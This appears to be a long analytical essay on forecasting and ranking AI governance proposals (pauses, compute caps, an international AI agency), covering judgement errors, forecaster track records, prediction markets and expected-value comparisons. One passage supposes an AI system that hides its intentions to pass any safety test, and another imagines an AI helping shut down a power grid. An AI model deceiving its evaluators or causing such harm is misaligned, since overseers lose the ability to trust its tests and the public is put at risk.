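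The share of Americans who want to slow AI down has barely changed. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, lists an August 2023 poll in which 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI down and a March 2026 poll in which 66 percent of Americans agreed that it needs to slow. The pollsters asked different questions, so the small drop means little. But how much people cared did change, as did what leaders would say in public. Elmore reports that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion and guns. A strategist should therefore track agreement, intensity and public statements separately, and check how much each has changed in past periods as long as the one being forecast.

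### Misjudging what other people think

A senator who privately favours a compute cap may stay silent because voters and colleagues seem to oppose it. When many people are wrong in the same way about what most people think, psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance". Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 Americans to estimate public support for four major climate policies. The average estimate for each policy was between 37 and 43 percent, while actual support was between 66 and 80 percent.

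In a survey reported in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017), 64 percent of Americans expected the United States to keep its promises under a 2014 climate agreement with China. Those who expected this guessed, on average, that 59 percent of Americans did too, while those who didn't expect it guessed 40 percent. Both groups guessed too low, and each group's guess leaned towards its own opinion. Congressional staff, who have good reason to know what voters want, made the same two errors about regulating carbon dioxide, although only about 100 of them answered.

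Americans in an online sample also misjudged Chinese opinion. They thought the Chinese public was less likely than Americans to believe that the world is warming, but 98 percent of Chinese respondents believed it, compared with about 75 percent of Americans. Similar mistakes about AI could make a deal with China look less likely than it is, although public opinion probably constrains China's leaders less than America's.

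Elected politicians also misjudge public opinion. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) reports on 3,765 surveys of American politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates, from 2012 and 2014. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, by more than 20 percentage points on issues such as gun control. In districts where most people supported same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one. One likely reason is that politicians hear more from some people than from others. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of Congress. A senator who hears about AI mainly from companies and investors could misjudge voters in a similar way.

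In the Niskanen Center podcast *Elites misperceive the public*, a researcher says that elites mostly assumed the public agreed with them, with less sign of a general conservative lean in their estimates. By that logic, a pause campaigner surrounded by worried colleagues will overestimate public support for a pause.

Polling error may also explain some of the measured gap. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* used list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, without revealing their answer to the sensitive one. If people hide doubts from ordinary pollsters, actual support is lower than polls show, and those who guessed low were less wrong than they seemed.

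The best remedy is an anonymous survey of the group that matters, such as senators' staff. Without one, a strategist can average guesses from people on both sides. This reduces the effect of their own opinions, but not of their shared tendency to guess low.

### Forecasts that help cause the refusal

Suppose a treaty has a 10 percent chance of being signed if the main AI safety organisations work for it and a 1 percent chance if they don't. An influential adviser calls it hopeless, the organisations drop it, and no treaty is signed. The adviser will feel vindicated, but the outcome doesn't show whether the 10 percent estimate was right, because the organisations never worked for the treaty.

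Some experimental evidence suggests that gloomy information discourages people. *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers falsely told Americans that only a small minority believed in human-caused climate change and would consider acting on it. Participants became less willing to act. Often, telling people that a majority would act had no effect.

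Good news about other people's views seems to have less effect. Mildenberger and Tingley told some Americans that 98 percent of Chinese people believed in global warming, and their support for the climate agreement rose by 0.35 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Barnfield and colleagues showed half of a German sample real polls in which large majorities supported climate action. Two weeks later, these people still gave higher estimates of public support, but their own views and their sense of whether parliament would act had hardly changed.

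These experiments tested ordinary citizens, and the effect could be larger among the few officials and funders who decide whether anyone tries. They should ask for two forecasts, one that assumes a serious attempt and one that assumes none. (A forecaster whom none of them reads can safely give one.)

### Forgetting how unlikely past changes looked

Elmore, who organises the campaign group PauseAI US, says people forget what they used to find unthinkable, and calls this "Overton window shift amnesia". Elmore thinks they remember being slightly more progressive than average, but judge that by today's standards. Hardly any of the older people around Elmore supported gay marriage in 2000, but many now believe they always did. The Berkeley experts also thought extinction risk was too "weird" for politicians, but three years later Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, called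 it the country's most urgent priority.

This is one campaigner's recollection, but an experiment supports the general point. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the chances they had given to things that had happened.

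Elmore's list contains only changes that happened, so it leaves out cases like nuclear disarmament, which looked close to impossible in 2000 and still does. The fair test is to look up what experts wrote at the time about both reforms that succeeded and reforms that didn't.

### Picking the flattering precedent

Both supporters and opponents of an AI treaty choose historical comparisons that favour their case. Supporters often mention the Montreal Protocol but seldom the failed Baruch Plan. Elmore's example of gay marriage also helps supporters, since a country could legalise it without a rival's consent and without closing an industry. On the other side, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a forum post, compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, because most other progress would depend on the technology.

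The choice can decide the answer. Among the reference classes considered earlier, the chance of success within four years ranged from 5 percent for bodies that inspect great powers to 34 percent for nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow. A strategist can limit the damage by writing down which features a precedent must share with the proposal before checking how each case ended. Anyone who cites a success should also name the most similar failure. (Adding forgotten cases of restraint corrects the record only if the technologies were tempting.)

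### Is this time different?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AI make too much of its special features. *This time is always different* (Hanson, 2026) argues that nearly every huge change of the last few centuries was unprecedented in some respect, so opponents could always find a reason to treat it as an exception. It also argues that regions that blocked such changes did badly on average. Hanson therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually harmful, and doesn't think greater speed or intelligence is enough. He adds that nobody has seen a committee hold back a big change until it looked good and then allow it, and that such bodies typically block it indefinitely.

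The main reply is that the historical sample is too small to settle the matter. Suppose there have been 20 changes as large as AI and none killed everyone. If each had the same independent chance of doing so, that chance could still have been as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The record also couldn't contain a counterexample, because no one would have survived to write it down. One reader pointed out that Hanson's evidence on blocking comes from single regions, which fell behind others that went ahead. Under a worldwide pause, no country would fall behind others in this way.

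Hanson's claim about committees has at least a minor exception. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding them in 2017 after setting up a review process. That was a small field in one country, so it only slightly weakens Hanson's point about a global pause.

There are too few cases for Hanson to show that AI will be as manageable as earlier technologies, or for campaigners to show that a pause would end when it should. Both therefore have to argue from the details of AI.

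### Mistaking a poll for political will

A poll can find either support for an AI ban or opposition to it, depending on the alternative it offers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters about banning more powerful AI until research proved the systems safe. They favoured the ban by 63 percent to 17 when the alternative was no regulation, but opposed it by 66 percent to 21 when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres similarly fell from 57 to 38 percent once the alternative included safeguards.

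Voters are more divided over international limits. In a May poll for Fox News (2026), 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49 percent wanted it to act alone.

Support also shrinks when people have to vote on a policy. Jonathan Robinson of the political data firm Catalist and two colleagues compared about 200 ballot measures in American states with surveys on the same issues, as he explains in Grossmann's *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (2022). In Nevada, an estimated 86 percent of people supported background checks for all gun sales, but only 50.4 percent of voters approved them in 2016. The ballot's wording was longer and more legalistic, which may explain part of the drop. In follow-up experiments, reminding people that a policy would change the current rules reduced support, mostly among those who were unsure or only weakly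 in favour.

This complicates the case against politicians, because Broockman and Skovron used surveys to measure what constituents wanted. Some legislators who seemed to underestimate support for gun control may have been judging fairly well how people would vote. But this can't fully explain why legislators thought voters were more conservative than surveys showed. Popular conservative measures, such as parental consent for abortion, also did worse at the ballot than in surveys, so discounting polls would not by itself make voters look more conservative.

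Before treating a poll as evidence of political will, a strategist should look for a version that lists the policy's drawbacks, offers a milder alternative and makes clear that the law would change. Majority support for a pause in such a poll would be much stronger evidence.

### Expecting a crisis to help

A crisis can strengthen opponents of regulation as well as its supporters, yet many hopes for an AI treaty depend on a frightening accident. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) found that in American states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. They found no significant effect on laws tightening restrictions, under either party.

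If an AI system helped to shut down a power grid, a president who saw AI as a race might take over the leading laboratories and speed up military work because a rival could do the same. One participant in an online debate about pausing AI expected a public panic, but thought that by then governments and armies would want powerful AI too much to stop.

A forecast that relies on a crisis should specify who would be in power, what they already wanted, and which proposal they would have at hand. It should also include a probability that the response to the crisis makes things worse.

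### Inferring "can" from "must"

Someone convinced that only a long pause can prevent disaster may start to expect one because they can't bear the alternative. But governments don't become more able to act as the need grows. The need matters politically only if the people who decide recognise it and agree on the remedy.

In *Simulating the rest of the political disagreement*, another forum post, the writer admits making this mistake. The writer put the chance that alignment would need a pause of six years or more at over 60 percent, and assumed that anyone who put it even at 15 percent would join a coalition for a halt of ten years or more. The writer had changed one belief in an imagined opponent and left the rest the same as the writer's own. But someone at 15 percent may worry more about the other 85 percent of cases, or may prefer a plan that is more likely to work even if it leaves more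 risk.

One person's admission can't show how common the error is, but the error is easy to test for. The strategist can ask people who partly agree whether they would support the actual proposal, and count only those who say yes.

### Forgetting the amendments

A campaigner may estimate the chance that Congress passes "a compute cap" and then multiply it by the benefits of the cap as originally drafted. But legislators usually have to change a proposal to get it adopted, so the version that passes may have different benefits. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) examined ten pieces of American environmental legislation. Methods such as coupling a measure with other legislation or phasing it in could spread its benefits and costs, which affect its chance of adoption.

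By the time an AI cap is adopted, it might include an exemption for the military, a five-year delay and a ceiling above anything companies plan to train. Suppose the original version is worth 100 and has a 2 percent chance of adoption, while a weakened one is worth 10 and has an 18 percent chance. Together they have an expected value of 3.8. Someone who mistook the 20 percent chance that either version is adopted for the original's chance would calculate 20, more than five times as much.

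The remedy is to list the two or three versions most likely to pass and to value each separately. Some amendments could improve a proposal, for example by paying poorer countries to join, but supporters shouldn't assume that the amendments to their own proposal will improve it.

### Multiplying the steps

A treaty has to pass many stages, and a critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by multiplying together the chances of passing each one. The classic example is in *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984), a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, that achieved very little although almost everyone supported it. The programme needed about 70 separate agreements. If each had a 95 percent chance and all were independent, the chance of getting every one would be under 3 percent.

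But many federal programmes work, so something is wrong with the calculation. Bowen (1982) replied that the steps affect one another and that officials can respond to setbacks. They can try again after a refusal, combine several approvals into one, or use early agreements to persuade others to join. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the supposed proof depended on its assumptions.

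An AI treaty might take six steps: the American and Chinese governments open talks, they agree on a text, the US Senate approves it, China ratifies it, both countries admit inspectors, and both keep to the limits for two years. The probabilities below are invented.

| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Each step has a 50% chance, independently | 2% |
| Each step has a 50% chance, but governments can try it twice | 18% |
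| The first step has a 50% chance, and each later one 80% if those before it succeed | 16% |
| Two independent routes exist, each like the one in the previous row | 30% |
| Each step has an 80% chance, independently | 26% |

The last row shows the optimistic version of the error. Someone who thinks every step is likely may conclude that the treaty is likely, when it would fail about three times in four. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found a similar mistake in betting experiments. Most people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90 percent red marbles, which has a 48 percent chance, to a bet with a 50 percent chance. They also undervalued bets they could win by succeeding once in seven tries. People therefore tend to overestimate the chances of plans in which everything has to go right, and to underestimate the value of having several ways to succeed.

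A careful estimate gives the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, then adds the chance of succeeding through second attempts or other routes. Backup routes often add less than they seem to, because a president who blocks one treaty will probably block the next.

### Demanding detail from one side only

One error is to question an opposing strategy more closely than one's own. Some critics of a pause reasonably ask how inspectors would find every hidden data centre, but never ask how companies would recognise a dangerous system in time if development continued. Hanson, for example, objects that a body able to enforce a global pause would need "scary huge" powers, but suggests insurance against job losses without explaining how it would work. A reader asked who would write such a policy and who could afford to pay out. Campaigners for a pause make the same error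 when they demand proof that alignment will succeed on schedule but don't say how anyone would know when to end the pause.

In an experiment published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing.

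People often penalise a plan for being specific. The MIRI draft sets out thresholds, deadlines and inspection rules, so critics can attack each one, whereas a promise to develop AI responsibly offers very little to attack. Asking the same questions about both plans corrects for this: who has to act, by when, what happens if they refuse, and how would anyone notice that the plan was failing?

### Comparing a real plan with an ideal one

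The economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana approach", which compares an existing institution with a perfect one instead of with a realistic alternative. In AI policy, people often compare a pause, with all its political obstacles, to a moderate plan that they assume will work as intended.

In the comments on the forum post about half-allies, one commenter thought a pause very unlikely and preferred to work on cutting the risk of misaligned AI from about 70 percent to 35. Another replied that this more moderate plan assumed AI companies would do the necessary research, and saw little sign of it. The first agreed that the companies weren't engaging with the hardest problems, but still thought the plan better than hoping for a pause. If there is a 50 percent chance that companies adopt the moderate plan, and a 20 percent chance that it then halves the risk, the expected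 reduction is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 35 if the plan were certain to work.

Supporters of a pause can make the reverse mistake by comparing a treaty that every state obeys for decades with the safety policies companies have today. A fair comparison would use the version of each plan that governments or companies would probably adopt, and include the cheating, delays and weak enforcement that would probably follow.

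## How can the proposals be given probabilities and ranked?

Anyone comparing the realistic versions of two plans needs at least a rough probability for each, because words like "unlikely" are too vague. In mid-2026, Hahn called a global pause "structurally unlikely" in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. In August, the forum post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* called a pause or slowdown "pretty likely". It is hard to tell how far the two disagree, since "unlikely" could mean 2 percent or 40, and a slowdown could be much milder than a pause.

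### How good are political forecasters?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting some 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than chance on average, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. About 15 percent of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened. An expert's statement that a treaty has no chance is therefore decent evidence that the treaty is unlikely, but not that it is impossible.

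Tetlock's later results were more encouraging. In 2011 an American intelligence agency began a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock's team entered several thousand volunteers. Most of the questions had answers within about a year. The organisers used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The best forecasters of the first year scored roughly 0.13 as a group, and everyone else scored about 0.19. Some of the best forecasters were presumably lucky that year, but the gap grew in later years.

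The Long Now Foundation's account of a talk by Tetlock describes two methods that helped. The team gave extra weight to its best forecasters, and it moved the average forecast away from 50 percent, because people who each know only part of the evidence are too cautious as a group. One common formula for the second method is:

adjusted chance = p² ÷ [p² + (1 − p)²]

This turns 66 percent into 79 percent and 9 percent into 1 percent. Applying it to forecasts about an AI treaty would be risky, because forecasters who have all read the same news don't each have separate evidence.

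Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Tetlock found that experts' forecasts got close to chance about five years ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help even over decades, but only in some subjects. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI treaties.

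According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, many old forecasts can't be scored because they were too vague or nobody kept the data needed to check them. Some that can be checked look accurate. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly and fairly smoothly, whereas a few leaders could agree to a treaty, or abandon one, in a week.

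Forecasts of rare events are also hard to assess. Suppose a treaty has a 5 percent chance, and one forecaster says 5 percent while another says 1 percent. If no treaty follows, which is 95 percent likely, the second forecaster gets the better score despite being wrong by a factor of five. It would take about 70 independent questions of this kind, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster, and there have never been 70 comparable treaties between great powers.

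AI systems now forecast better than most people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, where people bet on future events. That is strong evidence of skill on questions that resolve within months, but it can't show how well the system would forecast a treaty in 2033. A strategist can also easily ask these systems for the chance of a treaty, of each step towards it and of several weaker versions, then check whether the answers are consistent.

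### What forecasters have said about AI limits

Several people and markets have estimated the probability of limits on AI. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the United States and China will sign such a treaty before certain years, and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks whether both will belong to one. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is a small play-money market.

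| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Outcome | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A participant in the written debate on pausing | Legal limits that delay advanced AI by over ten years and have no fixed end | None | 10–50% |
| January 2025 | Metaculus | US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI | Before 2030 | 35% |
| July 2025 | Metaculus | US and China belong to such a treaty | 2030 | 19% |
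| March 2026 | Manifold | International moratorium on frontier AI, with serious enforcement | End of 2033 | 23% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | US and China agree to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | 9% |
| October 2026 | Polymarket traders | Anthropic pauses AI training | End of October 2026 | 40% |

Besides a treaty, the 2023 estimate includes national laws, temporary halts that governments keep extending, and rules so strict that they amount to a ban. It has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong.

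The other long-range forecasts have different deadlines, but they can be converted to a yearly rate:

yearly rate = −ln(1 − chance) ÷ years until the deadline

The June 2026 forecast of 9 percent is equivalent to about 3.8 percent a year, and Manifold's 23 percent to about 3.4 percent a year. Either rate would give a 12 to 14 percent chance by the end of 2030. But the two rates should differ more, because an enforced international moratorium is much harder to achieve than some agreed limit between two countries.

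Manifold's figure is probably too high. Only a few people had traded in the market, and markets tend to overprice unlikely events that are years away. If a bet on an event costs 5 cents and pays a dollar if it happens, someone betting against it has to tie up 95 cents to earn 5. Over seven years that is a return of about 0.7 percent a year, so few people bother to correct the price.

For 2030, 2035 and 2040, the forecast chance of belonging to a treaty is 51 to 56 percent of the forecast chance of signing one. Forecasters may therefore expect about half of the possible treaties to fail at ratification or collapse soon afterwards. However, only 19 people made the forecasts about signing, and the two sets of forecasts were made six months apart, so this is weak evidence about a treaty's chance of lasting.

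All these treaty forecasts also predate the Hugging Face attack in July and everything that followed it.

The Polymarket price concerned a much nearer event. On 10 October, traders saw a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would pause training within three weeks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic isn't known to have paused, so those who bet against a pause very probably won. Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run on 30 November, a month after the deadline, and postponing one run might not have counted as a pause.

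If the market settled at "no", the 40 percent forecast scores 0.16, and somebody who had said 10 percent scores 0.01. One result can't show that the price was wrong, since an event with a 40 percent chance happens less than half the time. The traders may also have been right that Anthropic was about to slow down but wrong about when and how. Forecasts of an AI treaty could easily go wrong in the same way.

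### An estimate for a US-China compute cap

A strategist can combine the record of past cases with the details of this one in six steps. All the numbers below are judgements.

**The first step is to define the outcome.** Here it is a numerical limit on training compute, in force by the end of 2030, that binds the United States and China and places inspectors in both countries. To count as lasting, the limit has to stay in force for five years.

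The second step is to take a base rate. The closest match for this cap is probably the record of bodies that inspect great powers, which gave a rate of about 5 percent over four years.

**3. Adjust for the case.** Several company leaders want slower progress, and the two governments have agreed to talk. Anthropic has also made a sacrifice by moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei still rejects a pause, but *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a promise that the company would stop if it ever concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. On the other side, Trump opposes global rules, the American government is tightening chip controls, and treaties have typically taken seven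 years from proposal to entry into force. These considerations seem roughly to cancel out, so the estimate stays near 5 percent.

**4. Estimating the chance of a serious attempt.** An attempt could count as serious if the two governments exchange draft texts containing numerical limits by the end of 2028.

**5. Estimate adoption given an attempt, and survival given adoption.** Each number should assume that the earlier stage has succeeded.

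**6. State a range.** The low and high columns below use values that still seem defensible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption, given an attempt | 8% | 20% | 35% |
| **In force by the end of 2030** | **1%** | **6%** | **18%** |
| Survival for five years, given adoption | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| **Adopted and lasting** | **0.5%** | **4%** | **13%** |

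The central estimate of 6 percent is close to the adjusted base rate, which is mildly reassuring, although the same person chose both. It is lower than the 12 to 14 percent implied by the markets, as it should be, because this cap requires inspections and most of the market questions don't. If the two methods had given 5 and 40 percent, the strategist would need to find out which assumption caused the gap before using either number.

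The range is wide, but it excludes both "impossible" and "likely". The stage to study next is the attempt, because its probability is the easiest of the three to update. Draft texts, negotiators' appointments and budgets for inspectors would all be visible well before 2030.

### Comparing two plans

Suppose that plan A, an ambitious treaty, has a 2 percent chance and would be worth 100, while plan B, a modest law, has a 30 percent chance and would be worth 5. (These chances already allow for collapse after adoption.) Then:

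plan A: 0.02 × 100 = 2

plan B: 0.30 × 5 = 1.5

Plan A leads. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that governments adopt plan A in a distorted form that does harm, at a cost of 8:

plan A: (0.02 × 100) − (0.10 × 8) = 1.2

Plan B now leads. The distorted version costs much less than the original would gain, but it is five times as likely.

This ranking is fragile. Plan A would lead again if its chance of success were 2.4 percent instead of 2, or if the chance of distortion were 6 percent instead of 10. No forecaster can tell 2 percent from 2.4. If A's chance of success could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent, its value could range from −0.3 to 4.2, so the two plans are too close to rank.

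That is common with unlikely proposals. Looking for the inputs that change the order can help, but adding decimal places doesn't. In this case, those inputs are A's chance of success and the chance of distortion, so a strategist might ask legislators' staff which parts of the treaty Congress would be most likely to remove. B's chance matters less, as long as it stays above 24 percent.

### Effort should follow the change, not the chance

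A strategist choosing where to work also has to ask how far the work would change these chances. A law that is certain to pass gains nothing from another campaigner, however good it is. The value of extra work is:

gain = (chance with the work − chance without it) × benefit

For a plan that might be distorted, the expected extra harm has to come off this.

Suppose a year's campaigning raises the odds of whatever it supports by a tenth. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The chance of success would then rise from 30 to 32 percent for plan B and from 2 to 2.2 percent for plan A. The campaign may also make the distorted version more likely, and its net effect depends on the size of that increase.

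| Effect of a year's campaigning | Gain from working on A | Gain from working on B |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the distorted version | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Raises the distorted version's odds by a tenth | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Raises the distorted version's odds by a fifth | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the second row, working on plan A is worth more even though plan B has the higher total value. This is because the totals include value that would exist without the campaign. In the third row, the campaign does a lot to make the idea popular but little to protect its content, so the time would be better spent on plan B.

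In this example, if the campaign for plan A adds more than about 2.4 percentage points to the chance of the distorted version, the expected harm outweighs the gain from making plan A more likely to succeed. Someone who thinks a proposal is good should therefore not assume that campaigning for it is good too.

The assumption that work changes all odds equally is only a starting point, because the effect also depends on what others have already done and who does the work. One more organisation will hardly matter if a hundred are already lobbying for plan B, but a small team could remove a real obstacle to plan A if nobody has drafted an inspection protocol for it. A former arms negotiator could probably do more for a treaty than for a state law on chatbots, and the reverse is probably true of a state lobbyist.

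### Would a flawed pause be worse than none?

Anton Leicht and supporters of a pause disagree about this kind of distortion. Leicht worked in German politics, lobbying and AI policy before writing about them, according to the short Roots of Progress profile *Anton Leicht*. His essay "Press Play To Continue" argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. He argues that the political process would produce a "second best" version, in which the United States stops alone, without strong export controls or limits on how companies use unreleased models internally.

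Leicht thinks this would be worse than no pause because the present situation is better than it might have been. Several companies compete at the frontier and none dominates. Democracies control the supply of advanced chips. There is no large stock of idle computing power that would cause a sudden jump in capability. A pause would hurt the companies and their investors, but others would keep looking for ways to build advanced AI, perhaps in government projects or with methods that need fewer advanced chips. Leicht would start with transparency rules, then add outside audits and, later, narrower measures against whatever dangers remain.

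*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a 2026 reply, rejects most of this. It argues that the purpose of a pause is to use the time to improve the situation, and that nobody would win the race Leicht wants democracies to lead. It also argues that a one-sided pause is unlikely because American security officials would strongly oppose it, leading the president to either veto it or negotiate an international version. If a pause does pass, it will probably be because many people understand the danger, and those people would want other countries included.

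Leicht answered that this requires a very particular balance of power. The movement would have to be strong enough to force a pause through Congress, but weak enough for security officials to delay it while they negotiated with China. People who want a pause because of jobs or electricity prices don't need export controls or a treaty, which both take a long time to set up, so a coalition that depends on them might well take the quicker domestic pause. Leicht expects people worried about extinction to have enough influence to make a pause popular, but too little to decide what it contains. According to the reply, this combination is improbable, and a movement against AI is forming anyway, so people worried about extinction would do better to join and steer it.

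In terms of the invented example, the two sides disagree about three numbers: how likely the distorted version is, how much harm it would do, and how much the campaign raises its odds compared with the full version's.

Leicht's point about coalitions is persuasive, because most voters who want slower AI have no particular reason to care about inspections in China. But there is some evidence for the reply. The moratorium on data centres that Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections. So at least some American politicians who want to stop construction at home have thought about rivals abroad. A draft by two supporters is still far from a law, and chip companies would lobby to remove the export ban. If the ban survived a committee vote, that would be a good reason to lower the estimated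 chance of distortion.

The harm from a one-sided pause depends heavily on how long it lasts. With an American lead of about seven months, a three-month pause would shrink that lead, while a three-year pause would probably put China ahead unless China stopped too. The length of a pause is also hard to predict. Scientists' 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments ended quickly, but Germany's three-month halt to some of its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete nuclear phase-out, which was completed in 2023.

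The participant in the 2023 debate who gave the 10 to 50 percent range feared the second outcome. If governments won't resume development until somebody proves that a new system is safe, they may never resume, because a system that hides its intentions could pass any test. The participant also thought a ban lasting decades would need something close to a global police state, because training would keep getting cheaper. A high chance of adoption was therefore a reason for this participant to oppose campaigning for a pause. A campaigner who wants a pause but worries that it might never end could ask for the first draft to include conditions for resuming, since they may be hard to add later.

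### The four families side by side

The table compares the proposals in forms that governments or developers might plausibly attempt. The precedents are historical, but the choice of which are closest is a judgement, as are the other entries.

| | Global pause | Compute cap | International AI agency | Aligned sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must agree** | The US and China, then every state with enough chips | The US and China, plus chip-making states if the cap covers supply | The inspected states, or nearly all states for a monopoly | The host government beforehand, everyone else afterwards |
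| **Closest precedent** | The nuclear test moratorium of 1958, which collapsed in 1961 | The US-Soviet missile limits of 1972 | The IAEA for inspections, the failed Baruch Plan for a monopoly | None, though the Manhattan Project resembles the building stage |
| **Ability to check** | Good for large training runs, poor for research | Good at first, worse as algorithms improve | Only as good as the access states allow | Very poor, since nobody can yet verify an AI's goals |
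| **Time needed** | Five to ten years, perhaps one or two in a crisis | Three to seven years | Two years for a forum, five to ten for inspections, longer for a monopoly | Unknown, and limited by a lead of months |
| **Likely distorted form** | A one-sided halt, or one with no way to end it | A ceiling above any planned run, with a military exemption | A body that publishes reports but can't inspect | An AI that obeys one company or government |
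| **Useful first steps** | Chip tracking, and agreed conditions for resuming | Advance notice of the largest training runs | Shared safety tests and incident reports, training for inspectors | Alignment research, and public rules on who may direct the system |

Some of the proposals can be ranked by likelihood without forecasts, because one includes another. The MIRI version of a pause includes a compute cap and adds limits on research, so it can't be more likely than a cap that strict. MAGIC, the proposed international monopoly, can't be more likely than the cap it would have to enforce. The estimated chance of a compute cap by the end of 2030 is 6 percent. If a third of those caps were strict enough and came with research limits, the chance of the MIRI pause by then would be about 2 percent.

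A forum in which American and Chinese officials regularly exchange test results is much more likely than any of these, at perhaps 15 to 35 percent. The sovereign can't be placed on the same scale because, although its politics are difficult too, its probability depends mostly on whether alignment research succeeds within a developer's short lead.

A proposal's rank should depend on how much good it would do as well as how likely it is to be adopted. With a 2 percent chance of adoption, a pause would have to be worth three times as much as a cap with a 6 percent chance to have the same expected value, ignoring distortion. Someone who expects better algorithms to make a cap useless within a few years will think the pause is worth far more than three times as much. Someone who thinks a long halt would be a disaster will give the pause a negative value, so a higher chance of adoption will lower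 its expected value. Two strategists can therefore accept every probability here and still rank the proposals in opposite orders.

The US and China might still agree on first steps. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a continuing dialogue in which each side explains how it identifies and reduces particular risks, without negotiating anything. These talks could lead to informal understandings like the one in 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks could begin through the existing dialogue but, like shared testing, they wouldn't slow either country down.

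*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a forum post, suggests a treaty that would restrict AI only once models came close to being able to cause global harm. Governments would give up nothing when they signed, which should make adoption easier. The hard bargaining would come later, when one side thought the threshold had been reached and the other didn't. Such a treaty might therefore have a fairly high chance of adoption but a low chance of working when needed. Agreeing beforehand on how to test whether models had reached the threshold would help.

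Chip tracking and research on monitoring would make a pause, a cap and an inspectorate all easier to enforce, so a strategist should add up the gains. Suppose better monitoring raised the chance of a lasting cap, worth 30, by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of a lasting pause, worth 100, by 0.2 percentage points. The work would then be worth 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, and counting only the cap would miss more than half of that. Few of these gains would carry over to a sovereign built in secret, since the same monitoring would make the project easier for rivals to find.
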